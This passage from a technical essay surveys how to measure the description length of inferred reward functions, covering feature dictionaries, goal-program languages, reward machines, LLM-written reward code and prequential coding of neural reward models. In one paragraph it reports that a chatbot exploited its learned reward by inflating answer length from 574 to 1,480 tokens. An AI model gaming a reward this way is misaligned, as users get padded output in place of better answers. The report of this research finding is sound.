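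When both candidate goals use the same dictionary, it adds the same number of bits to each, so all three methods rank them identically. Those bits matter when the goals use different dictionaries, or when the alternative is that the agent has no goal. In Orseau and colleagues' test, describing the object that went to the magenta balloon as an agent took about 10 fewer bits than describing it as a device. Adding 2,048 bits to the agent description for a dictionary would have reversed that conclusion.

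Counting a dictionary's length only once seems right when the observer fixed the dictionary in advance and uses it for many agents. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats the dictionaries that researchers use to describe neural networks this way, as a fixed length that becomes negligible as the data grow. A feature that the observer adds after watching one agent should count in full towards the length of that agent's description. Otherwise the observer can move any amount of fitting into the dictionary without lengthening the description.

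Each feature also takes more bits to name in a larger dictionary, since naming one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits. On images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues found that very large dictionaries contained near-copies of whole digits and small ones contained fragments. The shortest descriptions came from a dictionary of intermediate size, whose features looked like pen strokes.

With enough varied data, the choice of dictionary may no longer be arbitrary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers data generated by a sparse dictionary. If the data are rich enough, no other dictionary that describes them exactly gives a shorter description, and any smaller one at least doubles the length. Something similar might hold for the reward functions of a large population of agents, but it would not help someone who observes only one agent.

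### A dictionary for any goal

If the observer can choose any dictionary without counting its length, any reward function can be described in one bit. The observer makes that function the only feature and uses the bit to set its weight to 1 or 0. In the four-cell corridor, a dictionary containing only "in cell 4" describes "cell 4 gives reward" in one bit and cannot express "every rightward step gives a reward". A dictionary containing only "moved right" describes the second in one bit and cannot express the first. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, so by choosing the dictionary, the observer has decided which reward function to attribute to the agent before it moves.

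Abbeel and Ng mention a less artificial example in a footnote. The true reward for driving is perhaps "personal happiness", which is easy to state in English but hard to define as a function of the simulator's states. A dictionary with a happiness feature would describe every driver's reward in one bit, but all the difficulty would remain in defining that feature.

Counting the dictionary's length prevents this, but the observer must then choose a language for writing the features. In a plain table, "in cell 4" takes four bits and "moved right" takes eight, because "moved right" needs an entry for each state-action pair. In a language with a short word for "right", "moved right" could be the shorter of the two.

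A weighted sum of listed features cannot express every reward function. Suppose a player gets a reward only for holding the treasure while the door is open, and the list contains "has treasure", "door open" and a constant. The reward is 0 when neither condition holds, so the constant's weight must be 0. The reward is also 0 when only one condition holds, so the other two weights must be 0. The sum is then 0 even when both conditions hold and the player should get a reward.

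This reward function therefore has infinite description length, and the observer will choose another, such as a weight of 1 on each feature. These weights may fit the behaviour perfectly in a game where the player can always get the treasure and open the door. In a game where the door is stuck shut, they predict that the player will still fetch the treasure, although the true reward gives no reason to. Vroman uses a reward of this kind, for squares that are both red and striped, to test methods that go beyond weighted sums.

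Abbeel and Ng prove that if the closest weighted sum differs from the true reward by at most a small amount in every state, the learned policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most a proportional amount. The goal attributed to the expert can still be wrong. They also note that giving every state-action pair its own feature makes every reward function expressible. The language is then a table again, and the length of a description grows with the number of states.

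### Learning which features matter

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, let the reward be almost any smooth function of the features and learn which features it depends on. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions that specifies how strongly the values at any two points vary together. Here the points are states, and the covariance of their rewards depends on their features x and x′:

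k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ Λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

β is the overall variance and Λᵢ is the relevance of feature i. If Λᵢ is 0, the reward ignores that feature. If Λᵢ is large, states that differ in it can have very different rewards.

The method searches for the rewards and relevances that maximise

log P(actions | R) + log P(R | Λ, β) + log P(Λ, β)

With the signs reversed and logarithms in base 2, these are the bits for the behaviour, for the reward function, and for the relevances. Suppose two states have a correlation of 0.9 and a variance of 1. Giving them rewards of 1 and −1 takes 13.7 more bits than giving both a reward of 1. Raising the relevance of a feature that separates the states reduces this cost, but the relevance has its own penalty of log₂(Λᵢ + 1) bits, which is 1 bit for a relevance of 1 and 2 bits for a relevance of 3. (The matching density has infinite area, so no code achieves exactly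 these lengths without an upper limit on Λᵢ.)

The method stores rewards at selected points and fills in the others from the covariances. Levine and colleagues note that, in principle, the number of points needed reflects the complexity of the reward. A reward with two constant regions needs only two well-placed points, however many states there are.

Their main test was a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The reward was positive within both three cells of the first colour and two cells of the second, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. The features were distances to the nearest object of each colour. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps, the method found rewards that produced policies as good as those from the true reward, including on new grids with the objects rearranged. It continued to do well as they added irrelevant colours, up to 12 in total.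 A linear method with a Laplace prior did worse because no weighted sum of these features equals the true reward.

In a highway test, the driver went as fast as possible but slowed down near police. With distances sorted into bins, the new method was only slightly better than the other methods on the original road but much better on new roads. The other methods had found rewards that fitted the behaviour but used the wrong features.

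Levine and colleagues chose these tests to be hard for linear methods, which they expect to do about as well as their own when good features are already known. Their method includes a penalty for each feature's relevance, but none for the original list of features.

Choi and Kim, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, penalise part of the list. They build composite features by joining simple ones with "and" and "not", and their prior gives lower probability to using many composites or many simple features. On a similar grid, their method needed four composite features, while the earlier method from *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* produced 21. Two of the four matched the true reward's conditions exactly, and the other two included an irrelevant colour. With four colours there are 128 simple features, so a plain code could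 specify a combination of two of them in 15 bits, compared with 1,024 bits for a table of the cells where the combination holds.

### Features from language

Recent work often uses a language model to derive features from people's instructions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) calls the choice of features critical to which rewards a robot can learn. Both that paper and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) assume that someone supplies a list of candidate features, so the length of the dictionary, as defined above, is not counted.

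*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) tests what happens when the list is wrong. Its system, FLEX, uses a language model to add missing features, broaden narrow ones and remove irrelevant ones after a spoken-style correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" The researchers compared it with three other ways of editing the list on a 9-by-9 grid, then learned a reward from demonstrations with each edited list. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour under the true reward and 0 the worst:

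| Fault in the original list | Only add features | Only remove features from a long list | Rewrite the list in one step | FLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Feature too narrow | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Irrelevant feature | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| All three faults | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

The researchers designed the scenarios around FLEX's three operations, so its lead isn't surprising. The differences among the other methods are more informative because they show how much the learned behaviour depends on the feature list. An irrelevant feature did little harm here, but an overly narrow one, such as "laptop" instead of "electronics", did a lot.

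Removing a relevant feature can be worse than keeping an irrelevant one. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm to carry a mug according to people's preferences about five features, such as distance from a laptop. Each feature had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, so there were 242 possible preferences, excluding indifference, and specifying one takes 7.9 bits. The robot's state was a list of 19 continuous numbers, so no finite table could list the reward for every state.

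A language model read each instruction and marked which of the 19 numbers mattered. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the unmarked numbers, the model's mistakes hurt performance, especially with more demonstrations. When they only penalised the reward for depending on unmarked numbers, the mistakes did little harm. A method without marks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform equally well. In coding terms, deleting a number gives infinite length to every reward that uses it, while a penalty adds a finite number of bits, which further demonstrations can outweigh.

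An extra feature can also do serious harm. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) inferred a reward for a chatbot's answers from 4,000 examples written by a stronger model. They trained a classifier to separate the examples from the chatbot's own answers using a few features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and topic, and used the classifier's score as the reward. They then took a version of the chatbot that had already learned to imitate the examples and trained it on this reward.

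With seven features, the trained chatbot beat the original model in 83.7% of comparisons that weren't ties. Adding answer length as an eighth feature reduced this to 58.1%. The classifier used squares and products of the features, so the eighth feature added nine weights. The classifier scored longer answers higher, and the chatbot learned to raise its score by writing more, increasing its average answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When Wiliński and colleagues kept all eight features but refitted the weights as the chatbot changed, answers stayed near 648 tokens and the win rate rose to 85.8%.

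## Programs in a domain-specific language

A domain-specific language (DSL) is a small programming language whose basic words, or primitives, suit one kind of task. In a DSL for goals, some primitives might name facts about the state, such as "has treasure" and "door open", and others, such as "and", might combine those facts. A program that uses "and" can express a reward for holding the treasure only while the door is open, which a weighted sum of "has treasure", "door open" and a constant cannot.

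### From grammar to code

A grammar lists the permitted ways to build a program. Suppose a player in the adventure game gets a reward for satisfying a condition, and the grammar allows four kinds of condition:

- one of the game's ten features
- not(condition)
- and(condition, condition)
- then(condition, condition), which requires the first condition to hold before the second

Each line is a production. The writer starts with one empty slot, fills it with a production, and does the same for any new slots that production opens. The choices form the program's syntax tree. If the four productions are equally likely, each choice takes 2 bits, and naming one of ten features takes another 3.3. "Has treasure" therefore takes 5.3 bits. The program and(has treasure, door open) takes 2 bits for "and" and 5.3 for each feature, or 12.6 in total.

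The reader always knows how many slots are still empty, so no program is the beginning of another and the grammar gives a prefix code. If production r has probability p(r), a program's length is the sum of −log₂ p(r) over every choice of production in its syntax tree.

Badly chosen production probabilities waste bits. If the four productions are equally likely, filling a slot creates 1.25 new slots on average, so a randomly generated program may never end. Programs that never end take up half of the total probability, which makes the code for every finite program one bit longer than necessary. Giving features a probability of ½ and dividing the rest equally among the other productions removes this waste.

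### Three prices for one program

Suppose an agent picks up the key, then the treasure, and keeps both. Two goals fit this behaviour: `and(has key, has treasure)` and `then(has key, has treasure)`. An observer can count the bits needed to describe each goal in three ways.

The simplest way to measure a program's length is to count its tokens, or separate words, and give each the same number of bits. This language has 13 words, so each takes log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. A second way is to use grammar probabilities fitted to goals that people have described. Suppose features make up 50% of the choices in those goals, "then" 30%, "and" 10% and "not" 10%. A third way is to use a language model, which predicts each word from the words before it. Suppose the model gives "and" a probability of 40% as the first word and "then" 5%, and in both cases gives "has key" a probability of 25% and "has treasure" 50%.

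| Method | Key and treasure | Key, then treasure |
|---|---|---|
| Token count | 11.1 bits | 11.1 bits |
| Grammar probabilities | 12.0 bits | 10.4 bits |
| Language model | 4.3 bits | 7.3 bits |

The two programs have the same token count, but the grammar makes "then" three times as probable as "and", while the language model makes "and" eight times as probable as "then". The language model's totals are lower partly because it can learn that "has treasure" often follows "has key", whereas the grammar assigns a probability to each choice separately. The totals also exclude the model's own parameters, which are needed to decode the program. Renaming "has key" to "x7" would change only the language model's figures.

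### Ninety-eight invented games

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to explore a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They collected 98 games and translated the participant's description of each into a program by hand. Every program has preferences, which describe what the player should do, and scoring rules, which turn the preferences into points. Some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends.

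A preference describes a sequence of events. In a throw into a bin, for example, the player must first hold the ball, then the ball must move without anyone holding it, and finally it must come to rest in the bin. An interpreter can run the program on a recording of someone's play and return a score, so each program is a reward function. Its rewards can depend on earlier events as well as the current state.

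Davidson and colleagues measured how often the games reused the same parts, ignoring which objects a condition mentioned. "The player holds a ball" and "the player holds a block" therefore counted as one structure. They found 126 structures, of which the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences and 63 appeared only once.

These figures imply about 525 occurrences. A code that treats all structures equally would use 7 bits for each. A code fitted to the counts would use about 3 bits for the most common structure, which appeared 62 times, and about 9 bits for each structure that appeared once. Encoding the objects would take more bits.

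Davidson and colleagues also wanted to generate new games, so they needed a score for how human-like a program is. They used a weighted sum,

f(g) = θ · φ(g)

where φ(g) lists 89 features of the program g, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and θ lists their weights. The features include the size of the syntax tree, whether any condition is redundant, and whether players in the recordings ever did what the program asks. To learn the weights, the researchers made 1,024 damaged copies of each game by deleting a random part of its syntax tree and regrowing it from the grammar. They then adjusted the weights so that the real games scored higher than the damaged ones.

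This fitness score is not a description length. Training treats e^f as a relative probability, but f has a lower limit and the grammar allows infinitely many programs, so these weights add up to infinity and no prefix code matches them. Multiplying e^f by the grammar's probability for the program would fix this. The description length would then be the program's length in bits under the grammar, minus 1.44 bits per point of fitness, plus a constant. Davidson and colleagues suggest using goal programs as a prior for inferring people's goals, but they have not tested this.

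Programs sampled at random using only grammar probabilities fitted to the human games had low fitness scores and covered few types of game. A code based on these probabilities alone would therefore give fairly short descriptions to many programs that people are unlikely to adopt as goals.

The full method searched for high-scoring programs of many types. One hundred evaluators then rated 30 human games, 30 "matched" games of the same types, and 30 "unmatched" games of types that no participant had invented. They read descriptions that GPT-4 wrote from the programs and answered seven questions on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher the human games scored on four of these questions, with standard errors. The differences are in units from a statistical model of the ratings, not points on the five-point scale.

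| Question | Compared with matched games | Compared with unmatched games |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 0.20 ± 0.27 | 1.40 ± 0.28 |
| Understandable | 0.00 ± 0.33 | 1.04 ± 0.33 |
| Fun to play | 0.14 ± 0.27 | 1.02 ± 0.27 |
| Creative | 0.23 ± 0.31 | 0.49 ± 0.32 |

None of the seven differences between human and matched games was statistically significant, although the test could easily have missed a difference of half a unit. Unmatched games did clearly worse on the first three questions in the table, even after the researchers dropped the ten with the lowest fitness.

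The evaluators found games with higher fitness scores more human-like and more fun, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues think the score favours games typical of their collection. An observer who used the score as a prior would tend to mistake an unusual goal for a common one.

### A language designed around its examples

The programs for these games are short partly because Davidson and colleagues designed the language around the games. They started from the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems, and departed from it when a game contained something PDDL could not clearly express. They alternated between translating games and changing the grammar. They also left out six games that were unclear or under-specified and two that were too complex to model. Some of these might have had very long programs or no program at all.

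In one test, the researchers learned the fitness weights from 78 games and held out the other 20. The results were about as good as with weights learned from all 98. This shows that the weights generalise to new games, but the grammar had already been adapted to the 20 held-out games. A test of the language itself would keep the grammar fixed and count the bits needed to describe games that other people invent.

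Some goals may be impossible to express in the language. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program. A goal about school may therefore have an infinite description length in their language, while a goal about throwing balls has a short one. This difference reflects the bedroom the language was designed for more than which goals people find simple.

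### Reward machines

The interpreter for these games turns each program into a reward machine, a device with a small memory that reads events and emits rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) defines a reward machine by a finite set of nodes, a starting node, a set of input symbols, and two rules. Given the current node and input, one rule determines the next node and the other determines the reward. A separate labelling function converts each state of the environment into an input symbol.

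Suppose an agent on the 256-cell grid gets a reward for reaching a door after visiting a key. No table with one number per cell can express this, because the reward at the door depends on where the agent has been. A reward machine needs two nodes:

| Node | Input "key" | Input "door" | Input "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: key not visited | Go to node 2, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 | Stay, reward 0 |
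| 2: key visited | Stay, reward 0 | Go to node 1, reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |

With n nodes and m input symbols, the table has n × m entries. Each entry takes log₂ n bits to name the next node and b bits for the reward, so the machine takes

n × m × (log₂ n + b) bits

plus the bits for n and m themselves. Here n is 2, m is 3 and b is 1, which gives 12 bits. The labelling function takes more. Assigning one of three symbols to each of 256 cells takes 406 bits, although naming only the key cell and the door cell takes 16. As with a feature dictionary, most of the description may lie in the definitions that the machine relies on.

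The formula also penalises some kinds of goal heavily. Visiting eight places in a fixed order takes eight nodes and nine input symbols, or 288 bits with one-bit rewards. Visiting them in any order takes 255 nodes and a table of about 20,600 bits, because the machine must record which places the agent has already visited. In a grammar with "and", "then" and a primitive for having visited each place, the two goals have the same number of tokens.

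Earlier methods for inferring reward machines usually required someone to supply the labelling function. Shehab and colleagues infer it together with the machine's nodes and transitions, using only the environment and the agent's action probabilities after each history of states. If the agent is in the same cell after two different histories but acts differently, the histories must have led to different nodes. On the grid, an agent standing between the key and the door heads for the door if it has already visited the key and for the key otherwise, so the machine needs more than one node.

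Each such pair of histories becomes a logical constraint, and a standard solver searches for transitions and labels that satisfy all the constraints. The researchers prove that histories longer than |S| × u² steps add no information, where |S| is the number of states and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. For 256 cells and two nodes, the limit is 1,024 steps. There can be a huge number of histories of that length, so they also developed a version that extends only selected histories. They demonstrate the method on small grid worlds.

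Several machines can explain the same behaviour, and Shehab and colleagues call the one with the fewest nodes minimal. Node count is a rough measure of description length, because it is the same for a two-node machine with three input symbols as for one with 256, although their tables take 12 and 1,024 bits. It can still be used to compare goals. In the four-cell corridor, "cell 4 gives reward" needs one node. "Every rightward step gives a reward" needs two, because the machine's only input is the cell where each step ends, so it must store which half of the corridor the step started in.

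### Reward code from demonstrations

Some recent systems ask a language model to write the reward function in Python, a general-purpose language. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, start with recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random. A language model writes a set of candidate reward programs. The system then repeatedly picks a program, shows the model some states that the program scores badly, and asks for an improved version. It keeps the programs with the highest fitness:

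fitness = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

where D is the probability, calculated from the reward program, that a state came from the expert. The formula has no term for length. If a ten-line program and a thousand-line program assign the same rewards to the recorded states, they have the same fitness. Any preference for short programs comes from the language model's habits.

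Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions, and trained new agents on the rewards it found. They compared these agents with others trained on the true reward, and with GAIL, an earlier method that trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour. The table shows success rates:

| Task | True reward | GRACE, 8 demonstrations | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations |
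|---|---|---|---|
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Open a door in a given location | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Open the door that matches the key | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Move two balls to opposite rooms | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Many tasks with one reward program | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

GRACE needed far fewer demonstrations than GAIL. Agents trained on its rewards sometimes did better than agents trained on the true reward, probably because its programs also reward partial progress. GRACE lost its advantage over GAIL on simulated robots with many joints. On a humanoid robot, agents trained on its rewards scored at most 5,921, compared with 6,521 for GAIL.

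GRACE also produced rewards for the wrong goal. In the two-door task, its reward often ignored the order of the doors. In the ball task, it sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls, wherever they landed. A length penalty would probably make these mistakes more common, because a program that leaves out a condition is usually shorter than the correct one. Sapora and colleagues say that such errors are easy to correct with a recording of an agent doing the task incorrectly.

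The length of GRACE's code is a poor measure of the goal's complexity. One program rewards an Android phone user for setting a timer to the requested time. It has about 220 lines, most of which extract the time from the instruction and the screen. A BabyAI program gives 100 points when the target is directly in front of the agent, and otherwise a small reward that grows as the agent gets closer. The distance-based reward helps an agent learn and makes the program longer, but it doesn't change the target.

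Readable code can also mislead. In a program for a hopping robot, the comments describe a bonus for negative values of two state variables, but the calculation subtracts twice the absolute value of each, so negative values are penalised as much as positive ones.

### Goal programs and rational plans

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, infer a program that lists goals instead of one that calculates rewards. In their simulated tests, someone moves coloured shapes around a table, and a vision-language model proposes short Python functions to explain the movements. Each function takes the objects in a scene and returns one or more goals, such as "every red object is on the left", and can put them in order. A planner then estimates how reasonable the demonstration would be for someone with those goals, and the model uses these estimates to revise its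 proposals.

The method ranks programs by Bayes' rule. The prior should favour short programs, but Zandonati and colleagues mostly leave this to the model and describe the preference as implicit. In the prompt, they ask for brevity and say that a prior penalises function length. They include a description-length prior in their algorithm only as an optional step and give no formula for it, so a reader can't calculate how many bits of evidence would justify an extra line of code.

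They tested the method on 35 tasks, and compared it with the same model working without the planner's estimates. The table shows how often the inferred program led to the right result in new scenes:

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner's estimates | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects to places | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Moving objects to places | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Tasks with conditions, counting or ordering | 3 | 24% | 14% |

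With a real robot arm, the method found the right program for three of four longer tasks from a single demonstration. With three demonstrations, its programs led to the right result in 57% of new scenes, compared with 10% without the planner's estimates. Four tasks are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but both comparisons suggest that testing programs against rational plans helps.

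In the simulated tests, success was more common than finding the right program. Some programs were too specific, for example "top-right corner" when the goal was any top corner. They still passed because meeting the narrower goal also meets the broader one.

In this language, narrower places take more conditions to describe. "Top" needs one condition, while "top-left corner" needs three (top, left and corner). Each condition names one of six locations, so the corner takes at least 5 more bits if all six are equally likely. But in the subset code, the top-left corner had a much shorter description than the top row. An observer who prefers short descriptions would therefore favour the top row as the goal in this language and the top-left corner in the subset code.

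Repeated demonstrations can outweigh the extra words. In the version for the real robot, a demonstration that satisfies a narrow condition is stronger evidence for that condition if it would rarely hold by chance. If people aiming only for the top half ended up in the left corner one time in ten, each demonstration that ended there would add 3.3 bits of evidence for the corner.

The method can't recognise a goal that a demonstrator tries and fails to reach. If someone moves a mug towards a coaster but never puts it down there, any program that requires the mug to be on the coaster gives the demonstration zero probability, so the observer will reject the program however short it is.

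### Adding words to the language

Library learning turns pieces that recur in many programs into new primitives. In the bedroom games, "throw this object into that container" would be a natural primitive, since its three parts are the three most common structures.

Suppose the definition of a new primitive takes ℓ bits, each use of it takes c bits, and u programs contain it once each. Without the primitive, these programs spend uℓ bits on the repeated piece. With it, they spend uc bits, plus ℓ bits to define it once. The primitive therefore shortens the whole collection if

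u × (ℓ − c) > ℓ

This requires at least two uses. As in a larger feature dictionary, every other word also takes slightly more bits.

*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard measure of a library's value. It multiplies the size of each new primitive by the number of programs that contain it, and adds up the results. Size is the number of primitives in the syntax tree, so the measure is a token count. It does not subtract the length of the new primitive's definition or of each use of it. A primitive that appears in only one program therefore has a positive value, even though a full count of bits would reject it. The researchers also prove that finding the best single addition is NP-complete even for a very simple kind of program, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

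The definitions in a shared library, like those in a shared feature dictionary, don't affect the comparison between two goals. But adding a primitive that only one goal uses makes that goal's description shorter relative to the other's. In GRACE's tests on many tasks at once, the language model built a library of reusable functions even though it wasn't rewarded for saving bits. It wrote many new functions at first, but after about ten rounds it mostly reused existing ones.

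The best library also depends on which goals the observer expects to describe next. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build a series of black-and-white patterns from simple shapes. Participants could save any intermediate pattern for reuse. For half of them, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so saving finished patterns worked well. For the others, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part, and saving that part worked better than saving any finished pattern.

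The researchers compared people's choices with those of algorithms that save whatever best compresses past solutions. The algorithms could not account for people's choices, which suggested that people were anticipating later patterns. An observer of agents also chooses what to save. If the observer builds a library from a hundred delivery robots, deliveries get short descriptions, and the observer is more likely to attribute a delivery goal to the next machine, even if its job is to patrol the building.

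## Neural reward models

A neural reward model is a network that takes a state, a recording of behaviour or a chatbot's answer and outputs one number, the reward. It learns during training which properties of the input matter, so nobody has to supply a list of features or a grammar. It stores what it learns in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. An observer can copy the parameters exactly, but their number and precision are poor measures of how complicated the reward function is.

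### Learning rewards from comparisons

One common way to train such a network is to show people pairs of answers or recordings and ask which of the two is better. The standard model of their choices, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R is the sum of the rewards along a recording. If A and B have equal total rewards, the predicted probability that a person chooses A is ½. If A's total is higher by 2, the probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average of −log₂ P over the choices people made, measured in bits. A choice with predicted probability 0.88 takes 0.18 bits, and the opposite choice takes 3.07. With equal rewards, either choice takes 1 bit.

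Comparisons can distinguish goals that behaviour cannot, such as "cell 4 gives reward" and "every rightward step gives a reward" in the four-cell corridor. Suppose someone who knows the agent's goal compares two steps, right from cell 3 and right from cell 1. Under the first goal, the steps have rewards of 1 and 0, so this person prefers the step from cell 3 with probability 0.73. Under the second goal, both rewards are 1 and the probability is ½. If the first goal is true, each answer adds about 0.16 bits of evidence for it on average.

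### Why counting parameters fails

The obvious way to measure a network's length is to multiply the number of parameters by the bits in each. A network with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each takes 32,000 bits, whether it rewards cell 4, rewards random states or outputs zero everywhere. As with plain tables, an observer can't use this length to choose among reward functions.

The count also includes bits that have no effect on the reward. If a layer has 100 different units, reordering them along with their connections doesn't change the network's output. Recording one particular order takes log₂(100!) ≈ 525 bits.

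The total is also larger than any saving the network could provide. Each choice between two options takes at most 1 bit to write down directly, so 10,000 choices take at most 10,000 bits. A 32,000-bit network is longer than that even if it predicts every choice perfectly. An observer who minimised total description length would therefore list these choices directly instead of attributing a goal to the person making them. The gap can be much larger for modern reward models, which can have billions of parameters.

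Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, showed that a different code removes this problem for deep networks. They measured how many bits it takes to send the labels of an image collection to someone who already has the images. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, each in ten classes:

| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits |
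|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 199 | 166 |
| Parameters at 32 bits each | Over 8,600 | Over 428,000 |
| Parameters after compression | Over 400 | Over 14,000 |
| Variational code | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The parameter figures leave out the bits needed to encode the labels, so the true totals are higher. The variational code saves bits by storing each parameter only as precisely as the predictions require. The prequential code sends no parameters and compresses much better.

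### Coding the choices instead of the parameters

The prequential code sends a dataset one item at a time and codes each item with a model trained on the items already sent. For preferences it works like this:

1. The sender and receiver agree on a network, its starting parameters, a training procedure and a random seed. Both have the pairs, but only the sender knows which option people chose.
2. The sender codes the first choice using the untrained network's probabilities.
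3. Both train their copies of the network on that choice.
4. The sender codes the next choice using the updated network, and they repeat the process until the receiver has every choice.

The receiver can then train an exact copy of the final network. If cᵢ is the i-th choice and Pᵢ₋₁ is the network trained on the choices before it, the message takes

L_preq = Σ −log₂ Pᵢ₋₁(cᵢ)

bits. Blier and Ollivier saved time by retraining only at certain points and coding a whole block of labels with each version of the network.

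This total pays for the choices and the network together. To estimate the network's share, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, subtract the bits the choices would take if the receiver already had the final network Pₙ:

L(final network) ≈ Σ [−log₂ Pᵢ₋₁(cᵢ) + log₂ Pₙ(cᵢ)]

The description length is the area between the learning curve and the final loss on a graph of loss against the number of comparisons. A reward function has a short description if the network learns it from few comparisons.

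In an invented example, one person prefers shorter answers from a chatbot, and another prefers answers with fewer factual errors. Each compares 1,600 pairs of answers in which length and number of errors are unrelated. Both people are somewhat inconsistent, so the final loss is 0.5 bits per choice for each.

| Comparisons | Loss, shorter answers | Bits above final loss | Loss, fewer errors | Bits above final loss |
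|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.00 | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 201–400 | 0.75 | 50 | 0.95 | 90 |
| 401–800 | 0.60 | 40 | 0.80 | 120 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.52 | 16 | 0.60 | 80 |
| All | | 196 | | 390 |

Counting parameters would give both reward functions the same length, but the prequential estimate is 194 bits lower for "shorter answers". An observer can score any candidate goal this way by using it to label a set of pairs, training a fresh network on those labels and measuring the area under the loss curve.

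### When a hard goal looks simple

The area depends on when training stops. Suppose the observer in the example has only the first 400 comparisons. The network's loss is then 0.60 for shorter answers and 0.80 for fewer errors (next row of the table). Measured from these levels, the area is 100 bits for shorter answers and 70 bits for fewer errors. "Fewer errors" now looks like the simpler goal, but only because the network has not yet learned it.

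If the network never learns the goal, the loss stays at 1 bit and the area is zero. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) shows that purely random labels give an expected area of zero by their measure. A small area therefore indicates a simple reward function only if the final loss is also low.

The observer must also decide which data to use to measure the final loss. Donoway and colleagues use new examples, and call the resulting area excess description length. The formula above uses the training choices. The two results agree if the network predicts new choices as well as old ones. But if the network memorised all 1,600 choices of the person who prefers shorter answers, its loss on those choices would fall to zero, and the formula's estimate would rise from 196 bits to 996, the length of the entire message. Most of the extra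 bits would describe that person's inconsistencies.

Some reward functions have short programs but look random to a network. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider only programs that describe the data within a limited running time. They choose the program that minimises the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode the data using it, and call that program's length the data's epiplexity. They prove that the output of a secure random-number generator has almost no epiplexity for an observer with limited computing time, even though the generator can be a short program. A goal that rewarded answers according to such a generator would be simple in a universal language, but a reward model would learn nothing from comparisons based on it.

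### How far theory supports the estimate

Every bit in the prequential message codes a label, so it is not obvious that the area measures the length of a network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a connection. They call the area above the final training loss the regret, and show that

expected regret ≥ H(θ | inputs) − H(θ | inputs, labels)

Here θ is the final parameters and H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify something. The right-hand side is how many bits knowing the labels saves when specifying the parameters. If training involves no randomness, the second term is zero, so the right-hand side is the average length of the parameters in a code fitted to this training procedure and label source.

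The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as someone could assign if they knew its parameters and how training responds to every possible set of labels. Yang, Shi and colleagues argue that this condition usually holds when the network fits its labels closely and many sets of labels lead to the same parameters, but they cannot check it directly. With a fixed random seed, changing one label would normally alter at least the last digits of some parameter. The parameters would then identify the labels exactly, and the condition would require the network to predict every label with certainty, which a reward model trained on inconsistent human choices could do only by memorising them.

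Even when the condition holds, the regret is only an upper bound on an average, so bounds of 196 and 390 bits do not prove that the first reward function has the shorter description.

The experiments test a consequence of the theory rather than the bound itself. Yang, Shi and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, but no reward models. On CIFAR-10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between performance on training images and on new ones. On CIFAR-100, three networks that had barely learned their task had negative regret, which cannot be a bound on a length.

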